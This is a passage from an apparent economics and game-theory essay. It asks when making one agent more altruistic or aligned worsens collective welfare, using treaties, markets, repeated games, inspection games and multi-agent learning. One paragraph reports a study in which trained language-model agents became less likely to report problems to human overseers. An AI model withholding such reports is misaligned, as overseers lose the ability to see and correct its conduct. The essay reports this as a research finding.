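The example assumes that the treaty can't change. If it could, the aligned country could offer to cut 2.3 units in exchange for the second country cutting 1.75. The second would then get about 2.52 and accept, total cuts would be 4.05, and welfare would be about 3.92. Flexible bargaining recovers most of the loss here, though the aligned country makes a larger share of the cuts than it did under the original treaty.

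According to Brandt, Hoel concluded that it might not make much sense for environmental groups to push their own government to cut emissions unilaterally. Others have replied that one country's cuts can change what other countries believe. In Brandt's own model, the cost of cutting emissions is the same everywhere but uncertain. A country that privately learns the cost is low can show this by making cuts that would not be worthwhile if the cost were high. Other countries then want to cut more too.

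Brandt and Nannerup (2013), in *Unilateral actions as signals of high damage costs*, make a related argument about damage. A country that cuts early can show that pollution hurts it badly, which leads the others to accept tougher targets in the treaty that follows. Total emissions then fall, contrary to Hoel's result. Several conditions have to hold:

- The other countries don't already know how badly the country suffers.
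- The treaty responds to evidence of damage by setting tougher targets for everyone.
- The country gains more from the others' additional cuts than it loses from its own tougher target.
- The early cut is costly enough that a country with low damage wouldn't imitate it.

These replies are about self-interested countries, and they may work less well for a country known to be unselfish. A selfish country would cut early only if its costs were low or its damage high, so an early cut is evidence of one or the other. If a country would cut deeply in any case, its cut is weak evidence of either. The signal could still work if other countries mistook its motives, or if it published its cost data and they trusted the data.

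Brandt also warns that the country most likely to act first is the one with the highest estimate of how strongly the others will respond, and the highest of many estimates is probably too high. He compares this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the winning bidder tends to have overvalued the prize.

### When restraint spreads

When actions are strategic complements, other agents' responses help an aligned agent. In a constructed market, two firms sell similar but not identical goods, have no costs, and choose prices instead of quantities. If firm i charges pᵢ and the other firm charges pⱼ, firm i sells (2 − 4pᵢ + 2pⱼ)/3 units. Quantities q₀ and q₁ of the two goods are worth q₀ + q₁ − (q₀² + q₁² + q₀q₁)/2 to buyers.

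| | Firm 0's price | Firm 1's price | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both selfish | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.593 |
| Firm 0 aligned | 0.143 | 0.286 | 0.626 |
| Firm 0 aligned and commits first | 0.077 | 0.269 | 0.628 |

When firm 0 lowers its price, its selfish rival lowers its own to keep customers, and buyers gain from both cuts. Commitment makes the aligned firm cut its price more, because it can count on the rival to follow, whereas in the quantity market commitment made it produce less.

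Chirco and Scrimitore (2023), in *Privatization in an International Mixed Oligopoly*, report a similar effect from their earlier work on markets open to foreign competition, where a public firm that sets prices always leads private firms to keep theirs lower. But a public firm's high prices can also lead private firms to raise theirs. In the 2023 model, two countries each have a public firm that serves only its own country's welfare. If one country has many more private producers and the goods are close substitutes, its public firm charges more than the private firms to protect their profits. Privatisation can then raise the two countries' combined welfare.

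Complements can also give a few agents influence over many. Camerer and Fehr (2006) argue in *When Does "Economic Man" Dominate Social Behavior?* that a minority who care about others can lead a selfish majority to cooperate if their behaviour gives it a reason to. A selfish minority can also undo cooperation if it gives everyone else a reason to copy it. The proportions of selfish and unselfish people are therefore a poor guide to the outcome unless one also knows the incentives each group creates for the other.

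Emission cuts may have elements of both cases. Copeland and Taylor (2005), in *Free trade and global warming*, divide a country's response to cuts elsewhere into free riding, a shift of polluting production towards countries that haven't cut, and an effect of income changes on how much people will pay for a clean environment. They find that, with open trade, the income effect can be strong enough for cuts by rich countries to lead poorer ones to cut in their own interest. Greaker, Golombek and Hoel (2018), in *Global impact of national climate policy in the Nordic countries*, consider several ways small countries might influence larger ones, and judge developing clean technology the most promising. Cheaper clean technology lowers the cost of cutting emissions, which gives other countries a reason to cut more even if they care only about themselves.

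### Telling the cases apart

Bulow and colleagues show that firms' choices can be substitutes or complements whether they compete on price or quantity. Quantities are substitutes when demand is linear, as in the example with three rivals, but can be complements when demand has a constant elasticity, meaning that a 1% rise in price always reduces sales by the same percentage.

To predict whether a little more alignment will help, one has to compare the direct effect with the response effect, as in the calculation of firm 0's best weight. The sign of the response is not enough, because outputs are substitutes with either one rival or ten, but full alignment beats selfishness only with one rival.

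The hardest part to measure is how much the others change their actions in response. Past records can mislead, because agents often react to the same events. A rise in demand leads every firm to produce more, so their outputs move together even when they are substitutes. A better test is to change one agent's action for a reason unrelated to the others' circumstances, hold it there, and record what they do. The test also has to last long enough for them to finish adjusting. In the market with fixed costs, a test that ended before the third rival left would show that alignment lowered welfare, although it raises welfare by 6% once the firms have finished adjusting.

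## When a benevolent agent can no longer deter others

Selfish agents that deal with each other repeatedly often cooperate only because each expects the other to retaliate against cheating. An agent that cares about everyone may not want to retaliate, because retaliation hurts the group. A partner that knows this, or learns it by trial and error, can then cheat safely.

### A repeated prisoner's dilemma

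In a prisoner's dilemma, two agents each choose whether to cooperate or defect. In this constructed example, agent 1's payoff comes first:

| | Agent 2 cooperates | Agent 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Agent 1 defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A selfish agent does better by defecting, whatever the other does. If the agents meet only once, both defect and their total payoff is 2, although a total of 6 is possible.

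Repetition can change this. The discount factor, δ, is how much an agent values a payoff in the next round compared with the same payoff now. Suppose both agents follow a strategy called grim trigger, which means cooperating until someone defects and defecting forever after that. Cheating then brings 5 once and 1 in every later round, so cooperating is at least as good if

3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ),

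which holds when δ is at least 1/2. The threat is credible because a selfish agent's best response to a defector is to defect. Two selfish agents who are patient enough can therefore reach a total of 6 in every round.

Once agent 1 is fully aligned, it chooses the action that gives the higher total. If agent 2 cooperates, the total is 6 when agent 1 cooperates and 5 when it defects. If agent 2 defects, those totals are 5 and 2. Agent 1 therefore cooperates in any single round, agent 2 defects, and the total is 5. This is a large improvement on 2 for agents who meet only once, but a loss for agents who had been cooperating. If they respond to cheating by returning to the one-round equilibrium, agent 2 gets 5, the highest payoff in the game, in every round after it cheats. The total falls from 6 to 5, and agent 1's own payoff from 3 to 0.

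Agent 1 stops retaliating long before it is fully aligned. With two agents, an agent with alignment weight θ maximises its own payoff plus θ times the other's. Against a defector, agent 1 values defecting at 1 + θ and cooperating at 5θ, so it retaliates only if θ is at most 1/4. Cooperation survives up to that threshold, but above it the group's total payoff is 1 lower per round.

### A punishment that still works

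This argument assumes that the agents can punish only by returning to the one-round equilibrium. Suppose instead that an agent 2 that cheats has to do one round of penance, in which it cooperates while agent 1 defects. Both then go back to cooperating. If agent 2 refuses, it owes the penance again in the next round. If agent 1 fails to punish, agent 2 exploits it in every later round. Three conditions make this an equilibrium:

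- Cheating gains agent 2 an extra 2 now and costs it 3 in the next round, so it cooperates if δ is at least 2/3.
- Refusing penance gains agent 2 an extra 1 now and costs it 3 in the next round, so it does its penance if δ is at least 1/3.
- Punishing lowers the total from 6 to 5 for one round, while failing to punish lowers it from 6 to 5 in all later rounds. Agent 1 therefore punishes if δ is at least 1/2.

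Cooperation is possible again when δ is at least 2/3. Even a pure welfare maximiser will punish a cheat if sparing it would eventually harm the group more than the punishment would.

Cooperation is harder to sustain when agents are less patient. A two-round penance lowers the threshold discount factor to about 0.62, but no punishment can lower it to 1/2, the lowest value at which two selfish agents can cooperate. To deter agent 2 at 1/2, its discounted payoff after cheating would have to average 1 per round. The agents' combined payoff would then average at most 5⅓. If agent 1 spared agent 2 during its penance, the combined payoff would be 6 in that round and at least 5 afterwards, for an average of at least 5½, so agent 1 would refuse to punish. If agent 1 could commit to grim trigger in advance, a δ of 1/2 would be enough.

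Penance has another weakness when agent 1 is aligned. Once agent 2 has cheated, both agents would rather skip the penance and resume cooperating, agent 1 because the total would be 6 instead of 5, and agent 2 because it would get 3 instead of 0. Agent 2 could propose this every time it cheated. A selfish agent 1 would refuse, because it earns 5 from the penance round. An aligned agent 1 has to be sure that leniency would lead to exploitation before it refuses, and agent 2 has an incentive to persuade it otherwise.

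### When both agents are altruistic

*Strategic Behavior of Moralists and Altruists* (Alger and Weibull, 2017) studies the same game with doubled payoffs, but gives both agents the same weight on the other's payoff. As that weight rises from 0 to 1/4, altruism makes cooperation easier by reducing the temptation to cheat, and the discount factor that grim trigger requires falls from 1/2 to 1/3. Between 1/4 and 2/3, grim trigger fails however patient the agents are. Above 2/3, both agents cooperate even in a single round, so they no longer need threats. This middle range disappears if the payoffs are 10, 8, 4 and 0 instead of 10, 6, 2 and 0.

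Alger and Weibull don't analyze other strategies, but a different punishment can sustain cooperation. At weights between 1/4 and 2/3, an altruist prefers to cooperate with a defector and to defect against a cooperator, so the one-round game has an equilibrium in which one agent exploits the other. If both agents expect that whoever cheats will be exploited from then on, they can cooperate whenever δ is at least 1/3, which requires less patience than a selfish pair needs. This doesn't work if agent 2 is selfish, because agent 2 exploits agent 1 in the only one-round equilibrium.

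Concern about altruists' threats goes back to Bernheim and Stark (1988), in *Altruism within the Family Reconsidered*. They argue that altruists may be extremely reluctant to punish betrayal, and that an altruist's exploitability can lead family members to act in ways that leave everyone worse off. For example, an altruist may do something undesirable just to discourage later exploitation.

In one of their models, which Alger and Weibull restate, two people each own one unit of a different good and decide how much of it to keep. A person's payoff is the amount kept times the amount received, raised to a power such as 1/4. Sharing equally is best for the pair, but a selfish person keeps as much as the rules allow, which is 99%. Altruists with weight α each keep only 1/(1 + α) in a single round, so a breakdown of cooperation is less painful for them. If the pair punishes cheating by returning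 to the one-round equilibrium, the formulas give these thresholds for equal sharing:

| Weight both put on the other's payoff | Discount factor needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 0.33 |
| 0.5 | 0.39 |
| 1 | 0 |

These thresholds exaggerate the harm. At a discount factor of 0.3, a selfish pair can sustain equal sharing, but an altruistic pair with a weight of 0.1 can't. The altruistic pair can still sustain an arrangement in which each agent keeps 55%, which lowers welfare by only about 0.25%.

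Whether altruism makes cooperation harder also depends on how quickly the cost of giving rises with the size of the gift. *Can Altruism Hinder Cooperation?* (Nakao, 2008) models two people who repeatedly give each other gifts. If the cost rises with the square of the gift, altruism always makes cooperation easier. If it rises with the fourth power, small gifts cost very little, so even mild altruists give a lot without any agreement and have less to lose by breaking one. Cooperation is then hardest at intermediate levels of altruism. When both people put a weight of 0.1 on the other's payoff and 0.9 on their own, the discount factor needed to sustain the best gifts is 0.36, up from 0.25 when both are selfish. With squared costs, the same change lowers it from 0.50 to 0.47.

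*Socially Optimal Altruism in a Game of Sequential Punishment* (Povey, 2020) models a game in which people can also punish those who refuse to punish. Islanders take turns finishing a bottle of beer, then either walk to the bin or throw the bottle into a neighbour's garden. Throwing it lowers the neighbour's payoff by 1 and saves the thrower effort worth between 0 and 1. Later drinkers can punish a thrower by throwing their own bottles into that person's garden. Altruism makes people less tempted to throw a bottle, but also less willing to punish. It also makes punishment less severe, because an altruist cares less whether a bottle lands in their own garden or someone else's.

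Povey proves that when everyone is nearly but not fully altruistic, punishment is too weak to keep the island completely free of litter. He argues that too much altruism will often cause losses large enough to matter, but those losses must be small when altruism is close to full. If a thrown bottle does 1 unit of harm to others, people who weight that harm at 0.95 will throw it only when they gain more than 0.95 units, even without punishment. Each throw therefore leaves the group worse off by less than 0.05 units.

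Benevolence also has an advantage in bargaining that these models leave out. In Ellingsen and Johannesson's model, from *Promises, Threats and Fairness*, caring about fairness makes threats to punish less credible but promises to behave fairly more credible. The net effect depends on whether a relationship relies more on threats or on trust. In an experiment reported in *Who Cooperates in Repeated Games* (Dreber, Fudenberg and Rand, 2014), people who gave more money away in a separate task cooperated more when the repeated game had no cooperative equilibrium, but generosity made no clear difference when it had one.

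### The Samaritan's dilemma

Sometimes an agent's only threat is to withhold help. In James Buchanan's *The Samaritan's Dilemma* (1975, reprinted in 2025), a Samaritan chooses whether to help a recipient, who chooses whether to work. In the active version, the Samaritan prefers to help whether or not the recipient works. In the passive version, the Samaritan prefers to help only if the recipient doesn't work. In both, the recipient accepts help and doesn't work, although the Samaritan would be happier if the recipient worked. According to the economics publication ProMarket, Buchanan saw the dilemma as partly a matter of "strategic courage", which here means willingness to withhold help.

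A constructed example turns the passive version into a reversal. Helping costs the helper 2. It is worth 4 to a recipient who hasn't worked, but only 0.5 to one who has:

| | Helper's payoff | Recipient's payoff | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient works, no help | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Recipient works, help | −2 | 3.5 | 1.5 |
| Recipient doesn't work, no help | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Recipient doesn't work, help | −2 | 4 | 2 |

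The recipient chooses first. A selfish helper never helps, so the recipient works and the total is 3. Once the helper's θ exceeds 1/2, it will help a recipient who hasn't worked, because 4θ is then more than the 2 it gives up by helping. The total then drops to 2 because the recipient foresees this help and stops working. Once the recipient has chosen not to work, helping is the right choice, since the total would otherwise be 0.

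*Altruism and Strategic Courage. Inside Buchanan's Samaritan's Dilemma* points out that Buchanan assumed nothing about why Samaritans help. When the paper adds altruism to his original model, the dilemma arises only if the Samaritan also dislikes helping someone who doesn't reciprocate. The constructed helper has no such dislike, but it still faces the dilemma because its help is worth much more to someone who hasn't worked.

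Whether an altruist can reach her best outcome depends partly on when she moves. *Samaritan vs Rotten Kid* (Dijkstra, 2002) considers one altruist and several selfish agents. If the altruist moves first, she can generally reach her best outcome only if a small change in a selfish agent's action affects nobody else's payoff. The recipient's work meets this condition, so the helper in the constructed example could restore the total of 3 by committing not to help. If the altruist moves last, she can reach her best outcome only if the selfish agents can't manipulate what it costs her to raise their payoffs. The recipient lowers this cost by not working, so the condition fails.

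Altruists can also exploit one another. Alger and Weibull cite a 1988 model by Assar Lindbeck and Jörgen Weibull in which people save too little for old age because they expect others to support them. Everyone would gain from a binding commitment not to help.

### Altruists who spare free riders

In larger groups, people may contribute to a shared project partly to avoid punishment by the other members. *Is altruism bad for cooperation?* (Hwang and Bowles, 2012) models n people who each choose an effort e between 0 and 1. Each unit of effort raises every member's payoff by m, and choosing effort e lowers the contributor's own payoff by e²/2. Members then see what the others contributed and can punish them, which also lowers the punisher's payoff.

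How much a member values another's payoff depends on two motives. Altruism, a, applies to everyone. Reciprocity, r, makes members value a person's payoff more if that person contributed more than half the maximum, and less otherwise. The combined weight is a + r(2e − 1), and members punish anyone for whom it is negative. A contributor therefore escapes punishment if

e ≥ 1/2 − a/(2r).

Altruism lowers the minimum contribution that escapes punishment. When a is between r(1 − 2m − 4r) and r(1 − 2m), everyone contributes exactly that minimum, so contributions fall as altruism rises. This range is wider when members are more reciprocal.

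In a constructed example with ten people, m = 0.2 and r = 0.1, raising everyone's altruism from 0.02 to 0.06 cuts each person's contribution from 0.4 to 0.2, which is what a selfish person would contribute if nobody punished. The group's net benefit falls from 7.2 to 3.8.

Hwang and Bowles study altruism that rises among many members at once, but a smaller reversal occurs when only one of the ten members becomes more altruistic. If one member's altruism rises from 0.02 to 0.06, they stop punishing contributions just below 0.4. The other nine then face one fewer potential punisher at that level, and each contributes 0.377. The altruist still contributes 0.4, so the loss comes entirely from the others' response. The net benefit, after subtracting the harm from a little punishment, falls by about 5% to 6.8.

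These levels of altruism are very low. The model applies a to the average of the other members' payoffs, so in a group of ten, a = 0.06 corresponds to a θ of less than 0.01. Although the first small step towards alignment harms this group, making the one altruist fully aligned would help it. That member would then contribute the maximum of 1, and the group's net benefit would rise to about 7.7, more than at the start.

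The result also depends on why people punish. Hwang and Bowles assume that people punish for retribution, and cite experiments in which people punished even when this could not influence anyone's later behaviour. If people punished to change behaviour, altruism might lead them to punish more, because they would value the benefits to the rest of the group. Hwang and Bowles also note that altruism could not reduce contributions if members rewarded generous contributors instead of punishing free riders. A suitable subsidy for contributions would make punishment unnecessary.

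A similar problem arises in the evolution of groups. People who contribute and punish free riders can keep cooperation high, but people who contribute without punishing do slightly better because they avoid the burden of punishing. As these unconditional altruists replace the punishers, free riders can invade. The population changes because unconditional altruists become more common, not because any individual becomes more altruistic.

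### Inspectors who relax

A similar loss of deterrence can occur when an agent becomes less inclined to break rules and others stop checking on it. *Inspection games in arms control* defines an inspection game as a model of an inspector who verifies whether another party meets a legal obligation, such as a treaty. In a constructed version, the agent's payoff comes first and the inspector's second:

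| | Inspector inspects | Inspector doesn't inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Agent complies | 0, −1 | 0, 0 |
| Agent violates | −2, −1 | 2, −4 |

No pair of fixed choices is an equilibrium. If the agent always complied, the inspector would stop inspecting, and the agent would then start to violate. In equilibrium, both randomise. The inspector is indifferent when the agent violates a quarter of the time, because inspecting costs 1 and prevents a loss of 4 from each violation. The agent is indifferent when the inspector inspects half the time.

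When a game has no equilibrium in fixed choices, changing one player's payoffs changes the opponent's equilibrium strategy, not the player's own. Tsebelis (1989), in *The Abuse of Probability in Political Analysis*, argues that ignoring this leads to wrong conclusions about law enforcement. In his model, heavier penalties would reduce policing and leave the crime rate unchanged.

A stronger conscience can have the same effect as a heavier penalty. Suppose an uncaught violation also costs bystanders 6, which the inspector ignores. If the agent puts weight θ on everyone's welfare, the inspector's equilibrium rate is (1 − 5θ)/(2 − 5θ) for θ below 0.2:

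| Agent's θ | Inspection rate | Violation rate | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 25% | −1.75 |
| 0.1 | 33% | 25% | −1.83 |
| Just below 0.2 | almost 0 | 25% | −2.00 |
| Above 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Slightly better alignment makes the outcome worse because the inspector catches fewer violations. Once θ exceeds 0.2, the agent complies even without inspections and the problem disappears. The decline also depends on the inspector ignoring bystanders. If it counted their losses, welfare would rise with θ from the start, because the agent would violate only 10% of the time and the savings from fewer inspections would outweigh the harm from missed violations.

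*Crime and Punishment* (Bianco, Ordeshook and Tsebelis, 1990) contains two objections to Tsebelis's argument and his defense of it. William Bianco argues that the game should be repeated, which would let each side respond to the other's past behavior. Peter Ordeshook objects that two-person games are too simple for the subject and alleges technical errors.

An equilibrium also doesn't show how the players reach it. If the inspector keeps inspecting half the time after the agent's θ rises to 0.1, the agent strictly prefers to comply, so violations stop. They return only after the inspector inspects less often.

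The result also requires that the inspector can't commit to an inspection rate. If it could announce a rate slightly above 50% and keep to it, a selfish agent would always comply, and welfare would be about −0.5 instead of −1.75. At θ = 0.1, a rate slightly above 33% would be enough, and welfare would rise to about −0.33. With a committed inspector, better alignment therefore improves welfare by reducing the inspection needed.

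## Agents that learn at the same time

As in the inspection game, an equilibrium describes only where the agents' adjustments to one another end, if they do end. Software agents that train together, or keep updating after release, may spend much of their time away from equilibrium. As each agent learns to improve its own results, it changes the problem that the others face. When agents learn this way, better alignment can lower welfare even if the equilibrium stays the same.

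### When a resting point is stable

The simplest model of coupled learning is simultaneous gradient ascent. Let vᵢ be the objective of agent i and aᵢ its action. At every moment, the agent moves its action in the direction that raises vᵢ, and it moves faster where the slope is steeper:

daᵢ/dt = ∂vᵢ/∂aᵢ.

The agent calculates this slope as if the other agents' actions were fixed, although they are changing too. The agents settle at a point where every slope is zero. If each objective has a single peak in the agent's own action, that point is a Nash equilibrium.

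Whether the agents return to it after a small push depends on a matrix J with the entries

Jᵢⱼ = ∂²vᵢ/∂aᵢ∂aⱼ.

Entry (i, j) of J is the change in agent i's speed per small rise in agent j's action. The off-diagonal entries are the cross-effects between agents. A push along an eigenvector of J keeps its direction and grows or shrinks in proportion to e^(λt), where t is time and λ is the corresponding eigenvalue. The resting point is stable if every eigenvalue is negative. If an eigenvalue is complex, the agents circle the point, and the circles grow if its real part is positive.

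With two agents, the test requires that J₁₁ + J₂₂ be negative and that J₁₁J₂₂ exceed J₁₂J₂₁. If each agent's objective has a single peak in its own action, only the second condition can fail. This happens when the agents push each other away from the resting point more strongly than their own objectives pull them back.

*Auto-Aligning Multiagent Incentives with Global Objectives* (Kwon, Agapiou and colleagues, 2023) includes a borderline case. One agent loses xy and the other gains it, so the eigenvalues are i and −i, and agents that learn continuously circle the equilibrium forever. If they move in discrete steps, they spiral outwards. Kwon and colleagues prove that redistributing the losses without changing their total can't bring the agents closer to equilibrium. But welfare is zero everywhere in this game, so unstable learning can't lower it.

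### The same equilibrium, but a different path

A constructed example combines instability with a loss of welfare. Agent 1 chooses x, agent 2 chooses y, and their payoffs are

u₁ = −x²/2 − 3y²/2 and u₂ = −y²/2 + 2xy.

Welfare is the sum, W = −(x − 2y)²/2, which can never exceed 0.

If both agents are selfish, x changes at the rate −x and y at the rate 2x − y. x approaches zero whatever agent 2 does, and y then approaches zero too. Both eigenvalues are −1, so the agents settle at (0, 0), where W is at its maximum of 0.

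Now give agent 1 the objective W. Its action changes at the rate 2y − x, while agent 2 learns as before. The only equilibrium is still (0, 0), but the eigenvalues are now 1 and −3. Almost any push away from (0, 0) makes x and y grow together in size, and W falls without limit. If both actions start at 1, the outcomes are as follows:

| Time | W, both selfish | W, agent 1 aligned | x and y, agent 1 aligned |
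|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1 |
| 1 | −1.7 | −3.7 | 2.7 |
| 2 | −0.7 | −27 | 7.4 |
| 3 | −0.2 | −202 | 20 |
| 5 | −0.01 | −11,013 | 148 |

Agent 1 always moves in the direction that raises W, but W still falls. When both actions equal s, agent 1's movement raises W at the rate s², while agent 2's movement lowers it at the rate 2s² because agent 2 ignores the damage that a larger y does to agent 1. Agent 1 keeps moving x toward twice y, which is best for the group, and agent 2 keeps moving y toward twice x, which is best for itself.

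A selfish agent 1 doesn't react to y, which prevents this chase. Alignment makes it react, since x affects agent 2's payoff by an amount that depends on y. With an alignment weight of θ, agent 1's cross-effect is 2θ and agent 2's is 2, so the stability test requires 4θ < 1. Learning therefore settles at the best outcome if θ is below 1/4 and diverges if θ is above it. The earlier result that more weight on welfare moves an agent in the helpful direction holds only for stable equilibria, so it doesn't apply when θ is above 1/4.

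This is a true reversal, because only one agent's objective changes and the starting point stays the same. The loss is unlimited only if the actions are unlimited. If x and y must stay between −1 and 1, a fully aligned agent 1 and its partner end up at one of two new equilibria that the limits create, (1, 1) or (−1, −1), where W is −0.5. With these limits, the loss is largest just above θ = 1/4, where W drops from 0 to about −1.1, and it shrinks to 0.5 once θ reaches 1/2.

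Slower learning doesn't help agent 1, because J₁₁J₂₂ stays below J₁₂J₂₁ however slowly either agent moves. The pair still drifts apart, only more gradually. Agent 1 instead has to account for agent 2's reaction. If it knows that y will end up at 2x, it can work out that W will be −9x²/2 and choose x = 0. An agent that learns step by step can do the same by adding the effect of agent 2's expected reaction to its own slope, but it must then adjust less than a third as fast as agent 2, so that agent 2 has time to react.

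Aligning agent 2 as well also solves the problem. The eigenvalues become 0 and −5, and the agents settle at a point where x is twice y and W is 0. If they start at x = y = 1, they stop at x = 1.2 and y = 0.6. This fits a general result in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026). If agents share a reward, or their rewards differ only by a term that depends on their own actions, they converge to a Nash equilibrium when each follows its own gradient. That equilibrium may be a poor one, as the corner at (1, 1) is for the half-aligned pair.

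### Objectives that are right but hard to learn

Agent 1 had the right objective and was given its exact slope. Real learners have to estimate the slope from experience, which is harder for some objectives than others. Wolpert and Tumer (2002), in *Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox*, studied this problem in computer networks, where each router decides where to send data packets next. They looked for objectives that would make the whole network efficient if each router pursued its own.

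Such an objective has to meet two requirements. First, any change by one agent must raise its private objective exactly when it raises the global one. Wolpert and Tumer call a system with this property factored. They point out that it isn't enough for the private objectives to add up to the global one, because agents that each pursue their own part of a sum can still ruin the total. Second, the objective must be learnable, meaning that an agent can detect the effect of its own actions on its reward.

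Giving every agent the full team reward meets the first requirement but often fails the second. In a constructed example, 100 agents each make a good choice, worth 1 to the team, or a bad one, worth 0. While they all choose at random, the other 99 agents' choices give the team's total a standard deviation of about 5. An agent that sees only this total needs roughly 400 rounds before the benefit of its own good choice is twice the standard error. *Redistributing Rewards Across Time and Agents for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the same problem in modern training methods, where other agents' contributions add noise to each agent's gradient and slow its learning.

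A difference reward removes much of this noise. *Resource Abstraction for Reinforcement Learning in Multiagent Congestion Problems* (2019) defines it as

Dᵢ = G(z) − G(z₋ᵢ),

where G is the global objective, z describes what everyone does, and z₋ᵢ leaves out agent i. Nothing agent i does can change the subtracted term, so any action that raises Dᵢ raises G by the same amount. In the example with 100 agents, Dᵢ is simply the agent's own contribution, and trying each choice once is enough.

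Difference rewards make an aligned objective easier to learn, but they don't prevent a reversal. Suppose x drivers use a road and each needs x minutes, for a total of x² minutes. Without one of them, the total would be (x − 1)², so a difference reward penalizes that driver by 2x − 1 minutes. This is the driver's own x minutes plus one minute of delay for each of the other x − 1 drivers, which is what an altruistic driver counts. A few drivers trained on difference rewards could therefore do as much harm among selfish drivers as the altruists in the three-link network. In the game with x and y, a difference reward would give agent 1 the same slope as W, so the agents would diverge as before.

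### Wolpert and Tumer's routers

Wolpert and Tumer tested their version of the difference reward, which they call the wonderful life utility, on simulated networks of 5 to 18 routers. They compared the learning routers with shortest-path routers, which had full information about recent loads across the network and always sent packets along the path that was best for those packets. The learning routers simply found the most similar past situation and assumed that the same choice would bring the same reward.

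The researchers then added links to each network to see whether Braess's paradox would appear. Their tables give the cost per packet with and without the new links in 26 combinations of network, traffic and cost function:

| Network | Combinations | New links raised costs, shortest-path routers | New links raised costs, designed objectives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bootes | 8 | 7 | 2 |
| Hex | 8 | 3 | 1 |
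| Butterfly | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Ray | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Total | 26 | 18 | 5 |

The size of the harm also differed. New links raised the cost per packet by up to 31% for shortest-path routers, and by 0.6% to 7.5% in the five cases where they hurt the learning routers. In the Bootes network with the new link and light traffic, the cost per packet was 8.35 with shortest-path routing and 5.93 with the designed objectives, a gap of 41%, although Wolpert and Tumer give the largest gap as 32% in their summary.

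In the main experiments, however, a version of the algorithm with full knowledge of the network made about half of the learning routers' decisions, as a stand-in for a better learning method. Without that help, the learning routers did about as well as shortest-path routers on the Hex network and worse on the Ray network, so having the right objective was of little use on these networks until the routers could learn from it.

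Every router received its new objective at the same time, so the experiment doesn't test for a reversal. It is evidence that redesigning a whole group's objectives can work. A single redesigned router among shortest-path routers would be like an altruist among selfish drivers. Wolpert and Tumer's definition of a factored system includes the later consequences of an agent's action, but they left out the consequences that arise because other routers learn from the changed traffic, to make the calculation manageable. Agent 1 ignores the same kind of consequence in the constructed game, and this makes the collective outcome worse.

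### When a shared reward is enough, and when it isn't

Recent work with language models suggests that a noisy team reward is less of an obstacle than the example with 100 agents implies. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained a model to work as a small company, with a chief executive and up to eight specialists. They gave every agent's actions the same credit for the final result, without estimating what each agent had contributed. Average scores on 16 tests kept out of training still rose from 46.3% to 51.8%.

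One possible reason is that a single model plays every role, so all nine agents' experience trains the same model. The researchers also used large batches, which average out noise. In any case, the shared reward aligns the agents with the company's task, which isn't the same as everyone's welfare. During training, the agents kept refusing harmful actions, but in two of three test scenarios they became less likely to report problems to human overseers. Zarov and colleagues suspect this happened because nothing in training rewarded such reports, though they did not test this.

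Many standard methods fail on a much smaller task. *The challenge of hidden gifts in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Malenfant and Richards, 2025) describes two agents that move around a grid with two locked doors and one key. An agent earns a small reward for opening its own door, and both earn a larger one if both doors open. To earn the larger reward, the first agent to open its door must then drop the key for the other, which can't see where the key came from. With every method first tested, the trained agents ended up earning the larger reward less often than agents that moved at random. With several methods, they almost stopped dropping the key. One of the methods that failed was COMA, which estimates each agent's contribution by considering what would have happened if that agent had acted differently.

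Plain policy-gradient learners, which directly adjust their behaviour towards whatever earned more reward, solved the task once they could see their own previous action. Malenfant and Richards don't compare more and less aligned agents, so this isn't a reversal either. But they find that removing either reward makes success less likely. If that holds more widely, replacing an agent's private reward with the collective one could lower welfare because the agent would no longer learn the first steps.

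Kwon and colleagues report something similar for traffic. They trained simulated drivers on several global objectives, using a method that adjusts how much each driver counts the others' losses. Drivers trained to reduce both total travel time and inequality in travel times ended up with shorter trips than drivers trained to reduce total travel time alone. The researchers think the inequality term made learning more stable. So in this experiment, training on the objective that exactly matched welfare did not raise welfare the most. But the objective changed for all the drivers at once, and the result does not show what happens when only one driver improves.

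### Which equilibrium the learners reach

Many games have several equilibria, and a change in one agent's reward can determine which one the group learns. Reward shaping means adding rewards to guide learning. In the safest kind, each situation s has a potential Φ(s), and an agent that moves from s to s′ receives an extra reward of γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), where γ is its discount factor. Over a whole sequence of moves, these extra rewards cancel except for the starting potential, which the agent can't influence. Devlin and Kudenko (2011), in *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems*, prove that such rewards leave every Nash equilibrium unchanged, however many agents receive them.

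The payments still affect what the agents try early on, and therefore where they end up. In Devlin and Kudenko's experiment, agent 1 first chooses between a safe option worth 9 and a risky one. After the risky choice, the two agents earn 10 if their next actions match and lose 10 if they don't. The researchers compared three groups:

- Without shaping, the agents reached the outcome worth 10 in 72% of cases.
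- With potentials that favoured coordination, they reached it in 100%.
- With potentials that favoured a mismatch, they never reached it and settled for the safe 9.

The misleading payments lowered the agents' earnings without changing any equilibrium. But both agents received them, and rewarding an agent for failing to coordinate doesn't make it better aligned. The experiment shows that making one agent better aligned could worsen the collective outcome in this way, but it isn't an example of that happening.

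Raising an agent's θ is a larger intervention than this kind of shaping. *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games* (2014) proves that an extra reward of any other form may change the equilibria. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* applies this to cooperation, where a bonus for agent 1 when agent 2 does well creates a different game because it depends on what agent 2 does. In the prisoner's dilemma, giving both agents the sum of their rewards makes mutual cooperation the only equilibrium.

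In the most direct experiments on changing one learner's objective in this way, the change improved the collective outcome. Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, studied games in which two hunters do best by hunting a stag together, but a hunter who goes alone does badly. Suppose that hunting together brings each of them 2, foraging brings 1 whatever the other does, and hunting alone brings −2. A selfish agent will hunt only if it thinks the chance of its partner joining is at least 75%. An agent that gives both payoffs equal weight (θ = 1) will hunt if it thinks the chance is at least 37.5%. Because it is more willing to hunt, its partner learns to hunt too.

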